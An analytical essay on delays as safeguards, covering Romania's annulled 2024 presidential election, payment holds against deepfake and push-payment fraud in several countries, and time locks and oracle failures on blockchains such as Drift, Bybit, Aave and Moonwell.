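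According to *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report* (Rachieru, 2026), the president's office goes further and argues that the distortion evidently changed the outcome, because Georgescu went from 3% in the polls to 23% of the vote in two weeks. The jump shows that opinion moved late or that the polls were wrong, and some of it was probably polling error. A poll taken from 20 to 22 November already had Georgescu at 8%, and it overestimated both Ciolacu and another candidate by about five points. Even the part of the rise that came from TikTok does not measure the effect of breaking the law. Measuring that effect would require knowing how the same videos would have done with labels.

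### What investigators had added by the end of 2026

Two years later, the president's office concedes that the court's evidence was "incomplete at the time of the ruling", because the judges had too little time to verify it. The office says later checks have confirmed the indications the judges relied on. Dan won the rerun, so his office has an interest in defending the annulment.

Russia's role is still disputed. On 27 November 2026 Dan said in Brussels that the court had not annulled the election because of Russian influence. Hours later he clarified that he meant only the legal grounds (Agerpres, *Nicușor Dan*, 2026). He said that a 2025 report by the prosecutor general proved Russian influence, and that his own report would contain more evidence when finished. He had promised that report a year and a half earlier (Popescu, *Nicușor Dan*, 2026). On 3 December he said that it would describe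 links between Georgescu and Russia (Ionescu and Dinu, *Nicușor Dan*, 2026). Proof of such links would be politically important, but it would not show who paid for the TikTok campaign or how many people it persuaded.

Prosecutors also opened a criminal case over the annulment itself in July 2026, after 600 complaints (Marin 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*). The case is *in rem*, meaning it concerns the events and does not yet name a suspect. In November AUR published a report of more than 430 pages attacking the court's decision (Antipa 2026, *AUR prezintă raportul privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*). Georgescu is under house arrest in a case over an alleged fraud of more than a million euros, but a conviction would not by itself show how he won his votes.

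Only Georgescu's declaration of zero spending is therefore well established, because he filed it himself. The presidency also treats the missing labels as established. There is still no full public account of the size of the hidden spending, its source or its effect on the vote.

### The Venice Commission's conditions

The Commission published its report in January 2025, at the request of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. It set out when a court may annul an election, without judging the Romanian decision. Voters must be able to trust that their vote is final, so annulment is a last resort. The irregularities must raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. Requiring proof that they changed the result would be too strict, because nobody can count how many votes a breach of campaign rules changed.

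| The Commission's condition | The Romanian decision |
|---|---|
| A court that acts on its own initiative needs a clear legal basis | The judges relied on their general duty to oversee the election |
| Affected candidates can present their views and evidence | The ruling records no submissions from any candidate |
| The court explains its evidence and why the breaches may have changed the outcome | It cites the agencies' notes and gives no estimate of the effect |
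| The decision does not rest solely on classified intelligence | Iohannis had declassified the notes two days before, and they were the main evidence |
| Annulment does less harm than accepting the result | The judges did not compare the two |

Article 52 of Romania's law on presidential elections also deals specifically with annulment, but the court did not mention it in its ruling. The article lets competing candidates apply for annulment, and the Commission lists Romania among the countries that seem to require evidence that the irregularities more likely than not affected the result. Because the court used its general power instead, it did not have to explain how it met that test.

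Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* (2025) concludes that the ruling breached most of the Commission's principles, and the Romanian rights group APADOR-CH, in *Venice Commission*, finds several violations. They are probably right about the procedure. It is harder to say whether the irregularities were serious enough to justify annulment, since the Commission asks only for well-founded doubt about the outcome.

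The European Court of Human Rights also did not rule on whether the annulment was justified. It rejected Georgescu's complaint in February 2025, mainly because the right to free elections that he relied on covers only elections to a legislature, and Romania's president does not make laws.

### The case for the court

By 6 December the court had no good remedy short of annulling the election. Labels on the videos would have come too late for people who had already voted, and a fine would have left Georgescu in the runoff. Replacing him with Ciolacu would have meant relying on votes from the same distorted campaign. The court also could not rerun the vote in just a few districts, because TikTok reaches the whole country.

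The remaining choice was to let the runoff go ahead and investigate afterwards. Polls ranged from a two-point lead for Lasconi to a 26-point lead for Georgescu, so he might well have won. If he had, the court would have had to remove an elected president or leave him in office whatever the investigators found. Only some countries allow judges to cancel a result after the winner has taken office.

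This argument is strong for 6 December but much weaker for the week before. The security council had the notes on 28 November, but Iohannis kept them secret for six more days, during which the court confirmed the result. That delay caused much of the emergency. If he had released the notes at once, the judges could have postponed the runoff, asked TikTok for its records and heard Georgescu's reply.

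### The case against

Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) calls the decision "extreme and deeply concerning" in a state governed by the rule of law, and points out that the same court had ruled the other way four days earlier. *Romania* (2024), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, describes the evidence as vague. Lasconi objected too, although she was Georgescu's opponent. Ciolacu supported the ruling, which gave his party another chance at the presidency. Nobody outside the agencies could test the notes in two days, so people mostly had to decide whether to trust the agencies.

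Tens of thousands of people protested in the months after the annulment. Simion now faces a charge of inciting violence connected with the officials who rejected Georgescu's second candidacy, and he calls the case political retaliation. Elbers (2026), in *2024*, a newsletter on Romanian affairs, argues that officials cannot expect scepticism to fade until they provide the full account they promised. The court had said the ultimate purpose of its oversight was to restore trust, and by that measure the annulment has not worked so far.

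The court's current president, Simina Tănăsescu, who was one of the nine judges, says the ruling was not an isolated case in Europe, according to ACTMedia's *Constitutional Court's head* (2026). The Venice Commission lists earlier annulments. Ukraine's supreme court cancelled the 2004 presidential runoff over widespread fraud. Austria's constitutional court cancelled the 2016 runoff over leaked early results and careless handling of postal votes, and Alexander Van der Bellen won both the cancelled vote and the rerun. But those courts ruled on faults in how officials ran and counted a vote, while the Romanian court ruled on influence on voters' opinions, which is far harder to measure and which almost every losing candidate can allege.

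So far the court has not made it easy for the losing side to get an election annulled. It rejected the annulment requests of November 2024. After the rerun, a challenger asked for that election to be annulled too. Constitutional Court of Romania (2025) records the reply that the challenger had criticised the campaign without offering evidence, and Dan took office.

The more worrying precedent concerns incumbents. The ruling of 6 December followed a president's decision to publish secret notes when he chose, rather than a candidate's request. A less scrupulous government could release unverified intelligence about an opponent two days before a vote and hope that judges would act on it. The Commission's rule against relying solely on secret services would be the main protection against this.

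### Annulling a vote or waiting to confirm it

Cancelling trades after a crash leaves those made at sensible prices in place, but annulling an election cancels every vote. The annulment also did not restore the position before the covert campaign. The Commission points out that a repeated election always takes place in changed circumstances. In Romania, the eventual winner had not run the first time, and the two million people who had voted for Georgescu, the leading candidate, could not vote for him again.

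The annulment also delayed the runoff by 23 weeks. Romania Insider's *Romanian Constitutional Court annuls presidential election, orders complete restart* (2024) gives 21 December 2024 as the end of Iohannis's term, but Dan was not sworn in until 26 May 2025. Iohannis stayed on until he resigned in February, and an acting president then took over.

Suppose that the court had instead held back its confirmation for four weeks and postponed the runoff. The constitution would have allowed Iohannis to stay in office until a successor took the oath, so the country would still have had a president. If the checks had cleared Georgescu, or shown that the breaches were too small to matter, the original runoff could have gone ahead four weeks late. If they had confirmed the suspicions, the court could still have annulled the election, and the rerun would have come about four weeks later than it did.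 In terms of time alone:

a hold is worth it when the chance that it makes annulment unnecessary > 4 ÷ 23, or about one in six

That chance is hard to judge. If later checks did confirm the notes, as the president's office maintains, a hold would have ended in annulment anyway. The decision would still have been better, because the judges would have heard Georgescu and tested the evidence, and perhaps fewer people would have been convinced that they had staged a coup.

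Making every election wait four weeks is much harder to justify. If one election in 200 ran into this kind of trouble, the rule would add four weeks to every election and save, on average, less than a day per election. It would also leave winners uncertain of their position and give losers more time to stir up doubt. The Commission wants disputes settled quickly because a long check restricts the right to stand for office, but it accepts longer time limits for complicated questions such as campaign funding.

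A better rule would keep the normal deadline and extend it only when there is a specific warning, such as the security council's announcement of 28 November. The law would need to cap the extension and require the state to publish its evidence, or at least show it to the judges and the accused candidate, before the court confirms a result. An independent electoral body should decide when to extend the deadline, because an incumbent with that power would be tempted to delay an opponent's victory.

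An extension is useful only for questions that can be answered before it ends. Four weeks might have been enough to get TikTok's advertising and payment records and compare them with the declared budget of 0 lei. It would not have been enough to trace Russian influence in Romania, since the report Dan promised on the subject was still unfinished 18 months later.

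## Holding suspicious payments after deepfake fraud

Checking a payment instruction can take one phone call to the person who supposedly gave it, while a court may need weeks to find out who paid for an election campaign. In January 2024 an employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, checked the instructions only after sending fraudsters about $25.6 million.

### Fifteen transfers in Hong Kong

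The employee worked in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office. In mid-January he received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. According to the police account in the South China Morning Post, he then joined a video conference with people he took to be the chief financial officer and other company representatives. On their instructions he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five bank accounts over a week.

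He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office in Britain. Fortune (2024) reports that a week passed between the first contact and the company's inquiry. It may have been closer to two weeks, since Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) reports that the police heard about the fraud on 29 January, by which time all the money had gone.

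The only figure for recovery comes from a weak source, the security company PurpleSec's article *Arup Deepfake*, which says none of the money had been recovered by early 2025. The article also puts all 15 transfers on a single day, which contradicts the police. If the police are right and the transfers were of similar size, a call to head office after the first one would have saved about $24 million.

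The employee had been suspicious at first, but put his doubts aside before he paid. The fraudsters had supplied every face on the call, so together the faces were only one source, like the newsrooms that copied one another's tariff headline. The bank had no obvious reason to object, because the orders came from a member of Arup's own finance staff and Arup said nobody had compromised its internal systems.

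### Why the money is hard to recall

A bank can cancel a payment that is still waiting in its own queue. Once the money has reached another bank, the sender's bank has to ask that bank to freeze it, and can recover only what is left in the account. Payments in older systems often took hours to arrive. Instant payments arrive in seconds, so the bank has almost no time to cancel one after the victim sends it.

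The receiving account often belongs to a "mule", who lets criminals use it and can pass the money on just as quickly. Suppose a victim pays at 10.00, the mule splits the money among four accounts at 10.05, and accomplices have turned it into cash and cryptocurrency by 10.20. Even a victim who realises the truth and calls the bank within an hour, at 11.00, is 40 minutes too late.

The Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (April 2026) counts 260,000 reported payment frauds in 2021 and 2.8 million in 2025. Their value rose from 5.5 billion rupees to 229 billion over that period, though it barely changed between 2024 and 2025. Most are now authorised push payment frauds, in which a fraudster deceives the customer into making the transfer. Passwords and security codes don't stop these frauds, because the real customer enters them.

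The quickest safeguard is a name check. Since October 2025, EU law has required banks in the euro area to compare the payee name the customer typed with the name on the account before the customer authorises a transfer in euros. The bank warns the customer if the names don't match, and shows the correct name if they nearly match. The check takes seconds and is free for the customer. It is most useful against a forged invoice that gives a real supplier's name and a criminal's account number.

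But the customer can ignore the warning and pay. Someone who believes they are handling a secret transaction may not be surprised to see an unfamiliar name, and the fraudster can explain it in advance. India also offers a name look-up, and in most of its remaining frauds the victim chose to pay.

### Britain's four business days

British banks ordinarily have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day, but since 30 October 2024 they have been able to delay a suspicious one. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) sets out the conditions. By the end of that next business day, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must also need more time to make inquiries with the customer or a relevant third party, and it may delay the payment only as long as necessary.

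The extra time is at most three days, according to Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024). A bank that receives an order on Monday must therefore have grounds for suspicion by Tuesday evening and decide by Friday evening whether to make the payment. Britain's financial regulator counts the whole period as up to four business days in its guidance for banks (FCA, 2024).

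The bank decides when to release the money. It has to tell the customer about the delay, as the barristers Evans and Patel (2024) explain in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*. HM Treasury's draft of *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) also made the bank liable for the consequences of the delay, even if it never made the payment. That liability gives the bank a reason not to hold payments carelessly.

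The law lets banks delay a payment but does not require them to, as the FCA stressed in its consultation *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024). Their main incentive to delay one is a separate rule, in force since 7 October 2024, that requires them to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud. When the rule began, the limit was £85,000 a claim, and the sender's and recipient's banks each paid half.

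If a £10,000 transfer has a 2% chance of being fraudulent, the expected loss from sending it is £200, of which the sender's bank bears £100. The bank will therefore hold somewhat fewer payments than one that bore the whole loss, but far more than one that bore none. The rule doesn't protect a company the size of Arup, because it covers only consumers, very small businesses and charities.

The two rules began 23 days apart, so it is hard to tell how much of any later change in losses came from the holds and how much came from banks refusing or questioning more payments because they now had to pay for mistakes.

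### India's one-hour delay

The Reserve Bank of India's April paper proposed that the payer's bank hold every transfer of 10,000 rupees or more (a little over $100) for an hour, whether or not it looked suspicious. The payer could cancel the transfer for any reason during that hour. Payments to merchants, recurring payments and cheques would be exempt. If a transfer looked unusual, the bank would explain why and ask the customer to confirm it.

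The 10,000-rupee threshold came from the fraud reports. Transactions above it make up about 45% of reported cases but 98.5% of the money. If those shares held in 2025, the rule would have applied to fewer than half the cases but nearly all the losses, with the larger frauds averaging about 179,000 rupees and the smaller ones about 2,200. But fraudsters would have adapted, because under a limit on each transaction they would have had a reason, which they currently lack, to split a theft into payments of 9,900 rupees.

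Banks did not strongly oppose the plan. Rediff's *RBI UPI Delay Plan Gets Banker Backing* (2026) found that many bankers thought a little friction could reduce fraud, but they worried about the cost of new systems and wanted a threshold of about 25,000 rupees or more. Others feared that delaying every transfer would push people back to cash. Outlook Business' *Banks pitch Yes/No alert for risky UPI payments to fight frauds* describes the banks' alternative, a prompt shown only for risky payments. Answering "No" would cancel the transfer, and not answering would delay it by an hour.

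Rajesh Bansal, who used to run the Reserve Bank's innovation hub, raised a more fundamental objection in *Don't Build Speed Bumps on India's Digital Expressway* (Bansal, 2026). He argues that delaying payments treats a symptom, and that the underlying problem is that banks check identities poorly and let mules open accounts. He is right that fraud would be harder without mule accounts. But a bank can start holding payments long before it has removed every such account, and the Reserve Bank has been working on both payment delays and mule accounts.

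On 23 November 2026 the Reserve Bank published draft rules without the compulsory hour. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes 'Trusted Person' Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) describes the new version, in which any customer may nominate a trusted adult to approve transfers above a limit the customer sets. If that person does not approve within an hour, the bank cancels the transfer.

Under the November draft, a transfer would go ahead only if someone acted, whereas the April plan and the banks' alternative would let it through by default. The November protection is much stronger, but it is voluntary and does not cover the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's popular instant payment system. The customers most likely to fall for a scam may also be the least likely to sign up. In April the Reserve Bank suggested requiring a trusted person for people aged 70 and over and for disabled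 people, unless they opted out.

The draft also includes a "Stop Switch" that would let customers block all new outgoing payments at once. According to MK's *RBI draft*, customers could also cap their total payments for a day, which would deal with split payments. Comments are open until 14 December, and most of the rules would start in July 2027.

### Victims who confirm the payment

In EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*, a British minister defends the new power to delay payments by saying it gives victims time to change their minds. Banks would have longer to reach them and "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent". Some victims do change their minds when left alone for an hour, but fraudsters often stay on the line, warn the victim that the bank will ask questions, and supply the answers.

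Singapore has the clearest evidence that this is common. Its banks impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours after a customer activates digital banking on a new device, resets important credentials or pays somebody for the first time. During that period they may stop or limit outgoing payments. Customers can also lock their accounts. Yet The Edge Singapore (2024) reports that victims made the transfers themselves in 86% of the scams recorded in the first half of 2024. The figure does not show how many of them ignored a warning, but a lock that customers control does not protect them while they believe the fraudster.

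Under a law in force since 1 July 2025, police in Singapore can order banks to restrict a person's accounts and credit if an officer reasonably believes that the person is about to send money to a scammer (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act*, 2025). The power is meant for victims who insist they are not being scammed despite evidence to the contrary (Chua, *Police can control bank accounts of scam victims in S'pore*, 2025).

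An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police may extend it five times, for a total of up to about six months. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, people under an order can apply to the police for money to live on and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final. The order stays in force during the appeal. This severely restricts somebody who has committed no crime, and the police both impose the order and hear the appeal.

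The police have issued few restriction orders so far. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) counts 12 by 15 February 2026, fewer than two a month, and the police had lifted one of them. A member of parliament asked whether banks could instead set spending limits and let regular bills go through, so that victims would not have to apply for each withdrawal. That would be sensible, since a regular electricity payment is very unlikely to go to a scammer.

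### Holding the money where it arrives

A coached victim can get a hold at the payer's bank lifted by insisting on the payment. A hold on the receiving account doesn't depend on what the victim believes, and it leaves money to recover if the victim realises the truth an hour later. South Korean banks have long made recipients wait 30 minutes before withdrawing a transfer of a million won (roughly $700) or more at a cash machine.

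South Korean cryptocurrency exchanges impose a longer delay. Customers who pay in won generally have to wait 24 hours before moving the coins they buy to another platform, or 72 hours after a first deposit. Several exchanges suspended these delays, which created something close to an experiment.

Asia Business Daily's *"To Prevent Voice Phishing Abuse" Bithumb and Other Exchanges Resume Withdrawal Delay System* reports that the number of payments stopped each month over suspected phone scams rose from 13 to 402 at Bithumb after the exchange dropped its withdrawal delay. The money involved rose from 26 million won to about a billion. The number of stopped payments rose from 3 to 83 at Coinone and from none to 29 at Korbit. The exchanges have since brought the delays back.

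A rise of that size at three exchanges is strong evidence that criminals care a great deal about speed. It is weaker evidence of how much fraud a delay prevents nationwide, because some criminals had probably moved to these three from slower exchanges. Figures for stopped payments also leave out fraud that nobody noticed.

Exemptions undid part of the delay's benefit. Exchanges set their own standards for letting customers skip it, and between June and September 2025, 75.5% of phishing losses involved exempt accounts, according to Cointelegraph's *South Korea Tightens Crypto Withdrawal Delay Exemptions*. Regulators now expect common standards to leave about 1% of users exempt. India's April plan had the same weakness. It would have let payers exempt a payment or a payee from the one-hour delay, and the Reserve Bank acknowledged that fraudsters might persuade victims to do so.

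Holds on receiving accounts can also hurt innocent people. A shopkeeper may be paid for goods with stolen money, and the bank may then freeze the shopkeeper's account. Asia Business Daily's *Account Frozen by Voice Phishing?* reports that South Korea began a scheme in May 2026 to clear wrongly suspended accounts within five days, starting with banks. Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026) describes a proposal in India that would let banks immediately hold only the sum linked to a fraud and give the customer 20 days to explain it. The shopkeeper could then still pay suppliers from the rest of the account.

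The table sets out the terms of the main holds.

| Hold | Trigger | Length | Who can release the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, from October 2024 | Bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | Up to four business days from the order | The bank |
| Singapore, cooling-off period | New device, reset credentials or new payee | At least 12 hours | Ends by itself; banks may limit payments instead of stopping them |
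| Singapore, restriction order | Police reasonably believe the person will pay a scammer | 30 days, with up to five extensions | The police |
| South Korea, crypto exchanges | Deposit in won | Usually 24 or 72 hours | The exchange, by granting an exemption |
| India, April 2026 proposal | Transfer of 10,000 rupees or more | One hour | The payer |
| India, November 2026 draft | Transfer above the customer's own limit | Up to one hour, then cancelled | The trusted person |

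### Checking by a channel the fraudster does not control

In the £10,000 example at the start, with a 2% chance of fraud, a day's hold had to expose at least 12% of frauds to be worth its cost. Suppose the bank's only check is to ask the payer whether the payment is genuine, and nine out of ten coached victims say yes. The hold then exposes only 10% of frauds and costs more than it saves.

Calling back is better, provided that the caller looks up the number independently. For a company like Arup it would work as follows:

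1. An employee receives an instruction to pay an account the company has never paid before.
2. The employee ends the call or conversation in which the instruction came.
3. They find the executive's number in the company's own directory, and ignore any number or link in the message.
4. They ring that number and ask the executive to confirm the amount and the account.
5. A second person, who has had no contact with whoever gave the instruction, approves the payment.

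The order of these steps matters. If the second approver joins the same video call, the fraudsters can deceive both people at once. A secret transaction is also a warning sign, because secrecy gives the employee an excuse to skip the fourth and fifth steps.

A hold also needs to last long enough for the check to be made. In January, Hong Kong is eight hours ahead of London, so an employee who receives an instruction at 10 a.m. cannot expect to reach anyone at a British head office until about 5 p.m. A one-hour hold would have ended well before then. Britain's four business days would have been more than enough if the bank had called Arup's head office. Calling the employee would have done little good, because he believed the instruction until he checked it himself.

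Ordinary customers may not have a safe channel available. In September 2026 a young man in South Korea who had just left the army fell for a phone scam and went to withdraw his savings. Financial News (2026) reports that he saw a phone-scam warning on the floor by the cash machine and went straight to a police station, still carrying nearly 20 million won. Police found remote-control applications on his phone. If the bank had sent a warning to that phone, the fraudsters might have seen it first or hidden it, but they could not tamper with the notice on the floor.

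Customers also find it hard to tell a real call from the bank from a fake one. Singapore's larger retail banks now show a notification in their apps to confirm that a call is genuine, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). This helps only if the fraudster does not control the customer's phone.

India's trusted person is a second approver for private customers. The Reserve Bank argues that fraudsters are unlikely to be putting the same pressure on a daughter or friend as on the account holder. It also notes that the trusted person can block payments despite having no legal interest in the account, and that a genuine payment may fail because that person is on a plane. Under the November draft, a payment is cancelled if the trusted person doesn't respond, so someone paying a hospital deposit would need another way to pay. Irish banks avoid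 this by giving the trusted contact no power to approve or block payments. They call the contact when they suspect fraud, which helps only if the contact can talk the customer out of the payment.

Business Standard's editorial on the November draft, *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026), supports giving customers more control but argues that this must not replace banks' own duty to prevent fraud and compensate victims. The worry is reasonable, because a bank could blame the loss on a victim who had never set a limit or named a trusted person.

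The Reserve Bank has partly answered this. Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly* (2026) reports that the draft widens the definition of negligence to any act or omission by a bank that contributes to a fraud. That change would apply from January 2027, six months before the new controls. Regulators and courts will have to settle whether it covers a bank that sent an obviously strange payment without checking with anyone. If it does, Indian banks will have much the same reason to hold suspicious payments as British banks, even without a compulsory delay.

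## Built-in delays on blockchains

A bank that holds a payment has staff who can investigate it, make an exception or refund the customer. Blockchains leave much less room to correct a payment afterwards, so they show more clearly what a delay can do. A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what, kept by many computers at once. People can store programs on it that hold money and move it automatically, and no bank can call a transfer back once the computers have recorded it. American deposit insurance covers bank customers for up to $250,000, but *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that cryptocurrency has no similar protection.

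These programs cannot look up prices themselves. They get them from a data feed called an oracle and act on whatever number arrives, even if it is wrong or has been manipulated.

### A forced sale at a false price

Lending programs are especially vulnerable to a bad oracle. They have no legal recourse against a borrower who fails to repay, so they require collateral worth more than the loan. If the collateral becomes too small compared with the debt, the program lets anyone repay part of the debt in return for collateral worth slightly more, a forced sale called a liquidation.

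Suppose a borrower deposits $1,500 of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and borrows 1,000 DAI, a token designed to be worth a dollar. The lending program allows liquidation when the collateral is worth less than 125% of the debt. A liquidator may then repay half the loan and receive collateral worth 8% more than the repayment. For a few minutes, the oracle reports that DAI is worth $1.30. A liquidator buys 500 DAI elsewhere for $500, the program values them at $650, and the liquidator receives ether worth $702.

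| | True values before | Program's values at $1.30 | True values after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | $1,500 | $1,500 | $798 |
| Debt | $1,000 | $1,300 | $500 |
| Collateral as a share of debt | 150% | 115% | 160% |
| What the borrower would keep after repaying | $500 | $200 | $298 |

The borrower has lost $202, of which $150 comes from the false price and $52 from the bonus. If the program had waited until the price returned to a dollar, nobody could have forced a sale.

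Something very similar happened on 26 November 2020 at Compound, a lending program on Ethereum. The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations* (2020) reports that DAI briefly rose 30% on Coinbase Pro, the exchange that supplied Compound's price, and liquidators took $88.4 million of collateral from 124 users. The liquidations also cancelled debts those users owed, so they lost far less than that. If the terms in the example applied, they lost at most about 29% of the collateral, or $25 million.

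It is debatable whether this price was false, since somebody did pay $1.30. But Decentralise's *Compound's Reimbursement Proposal Fails* notes that it did not match DAI's price on other markets. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said some users thought the program had worked flawlessly, while others blamed a design that relied on one exchange. Compound's users then voted by a wide margin against paying the victims 8% of what liquidators had taken.

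A safeguard produced the false price at Aave, another lending program, on 10 March 2026. Aave caps the exchange rate of wstETH, a token that represents ether earning interest, to stop anyone inflating it and borrowing too much. The cap starts from a reference rate on a reference date and grows with time. According to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026), an update was supposed to raise the reference rate to 1.2282, the exchange rate seven days earlier. The reference rate can rise by only 3% every three days, so it reached just 1.1919. The date had no such limit and was updated in full. The resulting cap was about 1.1939, 2.85% below the market rate.

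Liquidators sold off 34 accounts for about $26 million in total and gained roughly 499 ETH (ether). Aave recovered 141 ETH of this and planned to compensate the borrowers with that ETH and money from its treasury. The borrowers could get their money back only because Aave chose to pay them.

An automated agent had made the update, its first, and Rekt's *Aave* reports that the change took effect one block later, about 12 seconds on Ethereum. Nobody reviewed it in between. LlamaRisk, a firm that monitors risk for Aave, says in its *Post-Mortem* (2026) that its staff noticed the unusual liquidations within minutes. It argues that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have revealed the error, because the 3% limit was a known rule. Even a short compulsory delay would probably have been long enough to catch the error if somebody had used it to run that test.

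### An hour's notice of each price

MakerDAO, the organisation behind DAI, built a delay into its oracle. MakerDAO's *Oracle Security Module (OSM)* describes a feed with two slots, one for the current price and one for the next. Once an hour, anyone may trigger an update, which makes the next price current and reads a new price into the next slot. The program acts only on the current price, so everyone can see the next price up to an hour before it takes effect.

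The watchers were originally the holders of MakerDAO's voting tokens, who could stop the feed or, in the worst case, shut the system down. MakerDAO has since become Sky, and Sky's *Security Mechanisms* says that Chronicle, the company supplying the prices, can now freeze the current price to block a bad one. Sky has also prepared emergency programs so that nobody has to write code during an attack. ChainSecurity's *Sky DSSEmergencySpells Audit* (2025) lists one that stops a single price feed and another that stops several. Borrowers can also use the hour to add collateral or repay part of a loan.

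Reading the price only once an hour also filters out some brief errors. A false price that lasts five minutes at a random time has about a one in twelve chance of entering the queue. But an attacker can choose the time, so people still have to check the queued price.

The delay does harm in a real crash. If ether loses 40% of its value within the hour, the collateral in the example is worth $900, but the program still values it at $1,500. Nobody can liquidate the loan, although it is already $100 short. The borrower could draw another 200 DAI at the old price and never repay, leaving the program $300 short. *ICOE*, an emergency guide for MakerDAO, describes the same kind of gap when an attacker pushes the oracle's price above the market's. A loan that has just reached the 125% threshold can lose another 20% of its collateral's value before it falls short, so the delay does no harm on most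 days. But lenders who use old prices need larger cushions, so borrowers have to tie up more money.

If nobody watches, a bad price still takes effect, just an hour late. The delay can be shorter because updates follow the clock. If nobody triggers the 10.00 update until 10.50, a bad price read at 10.50 can become current at 11.00. MakerDAO accepted this flaw so that watchers would know to check at the top of every hour.

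### Bybit: approvals given on a false screen

Delaying a price does not protect against a false instruction to the people who control the money. On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.46 billion of ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. At least three people had to approve any transaction from the wallet, and they did. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers had changed what those people saw on their screens.

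The screens belonged to Safe{Wallet}, an outside service that Bybit used to collect approvals. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* traces the break-in to a Safe{Wallet} developer whom the attackers had tricked earlier that month. According to BlockSec (2025), a blockchain security company, the signers had actually approved a change to the code of Bybit's wallet that gave the attackers control of it.

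Requiring three approvals normally gives some protection against one person's mistake. Here all three signers relied on the same altered display, so their approvals provided no more corroboration than the faces on Arup's video call. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends recalculating the transaction's digital fingerprint on a separate, secure computer and comparing it, byte by byte, with the one on the signing device, which takes minutes. A compulsory wait between approval and execution would also have let Bybit's staff, or outside firms, read the real instruction on the blockchain, which the altered screens did not affect.

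### Drift: a time lock of zero

A time lock is a built-in delay. *Governance Pause Delay* defines MakerDAO's time lock as the minimum time between a successful vote and the change taking effect. In April 2026, Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, had a time lock with a length of zero.

Any two of the five members of Drift's Security Council could change the program's rules. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs how attackers misled two of them into signing approvals that the attackers could keep and use later. On 1 April, at about 16.05 UTC, the attackers used the approvals to take control of the program. They then made it accept an almost worthless token as collateral at an enormous false price and withdrew real assets against it in roughly 12 minutes. BlockSec puts the loss at $285 million, and Drift puts it at $295 million.

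TRM Labs reports in *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In USD 285 Million Heist* (2026) that Drift removed the delay when it reorganised the council on 27 March. BlockSec and Four Pillars (2026), a research firm, say only that the delay was zero at the time of the attack, so Drift may never have had a longer one. Either way, the attackers could act as soon as they had two signatures.

Drift warned users publicly about two hours after the attack began. Its *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) puts the full pause at 18.31, more than two hours after the withdrawals had ended. Four Pillars recommends a time lock of at least 48 hours for changes like these. That would have kept the attackers out until the afternoon of 3 April, and any council member who looked at the pending change could have seen that nobody had meant to hand over control. But the delay would have worked only if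 somebody had looked, and no money would yet have been missing to alert Drift's staff. For that reason, the company now plans automatic alerts as well as time locks.

Later delays and freezes stopped a small part of the stolen money. Wormhole, a service that moves assets between blockchains, held up two transfers, together worth a few million dollars, until late July. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, froze about $3.4 million more. Four Pillars criticises Circle for letting much larger sums through in the first hours. Most of the money ended up in four wallets that the attackers control. Drift planned to start its compensation fund with about $3.8 million, or 1.3 cents for each dollar lost, and to add to it from future revenue and partners' money. Users who cash in early give up the rest of their claim.

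The emergency response also created a new false price. Two South Korean exchanges, Upbit and Bithumb, stopped deposits and withdrawals of Drift's own token, so traders could no longer bring in cheaper tokens from abroad. Four Pillars found that the price on Bithumb rose 135% in about three hours, to more than two and a half times the world price, while the token was falling elsewhere.

### When the time lock delays the repair

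A time lock also delays corrections. Moonwell, another lending program, made a routine change on 15 February 2026 that omitted one multiplication. As a result, its oracle reported cbETH, a token worth about $2,200, at $1.12. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous account, reports that automated liquidators began taking collateral in the same block. Moonwell's risk manager cut the borrowing limit within four minutes, which stopped people from borrowing the token at the false price. The liquidations continued because correcting the oracle required a vote and a time lock that together lasted five days.

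About 181 borrowers had lost roughly $2.68 million by 18 February, according to a summary on the exchange MEXC's website (2026). The planned compensation would return about $310,000 at once and the rest over a year. Moonwell was also left with $1.78 million of loans that no collateral covered.

The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had helped write the change. A second AI tool and human reviewers checked it, and 99.1% of the votes cast were in favour. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later accepted that a senior developer could have made the same mistake, but still faulted the testing. The voting period gave everyone time to compare the new price with the market, but nobody caught the error, and the delay did a great deal of harm after the change was made.

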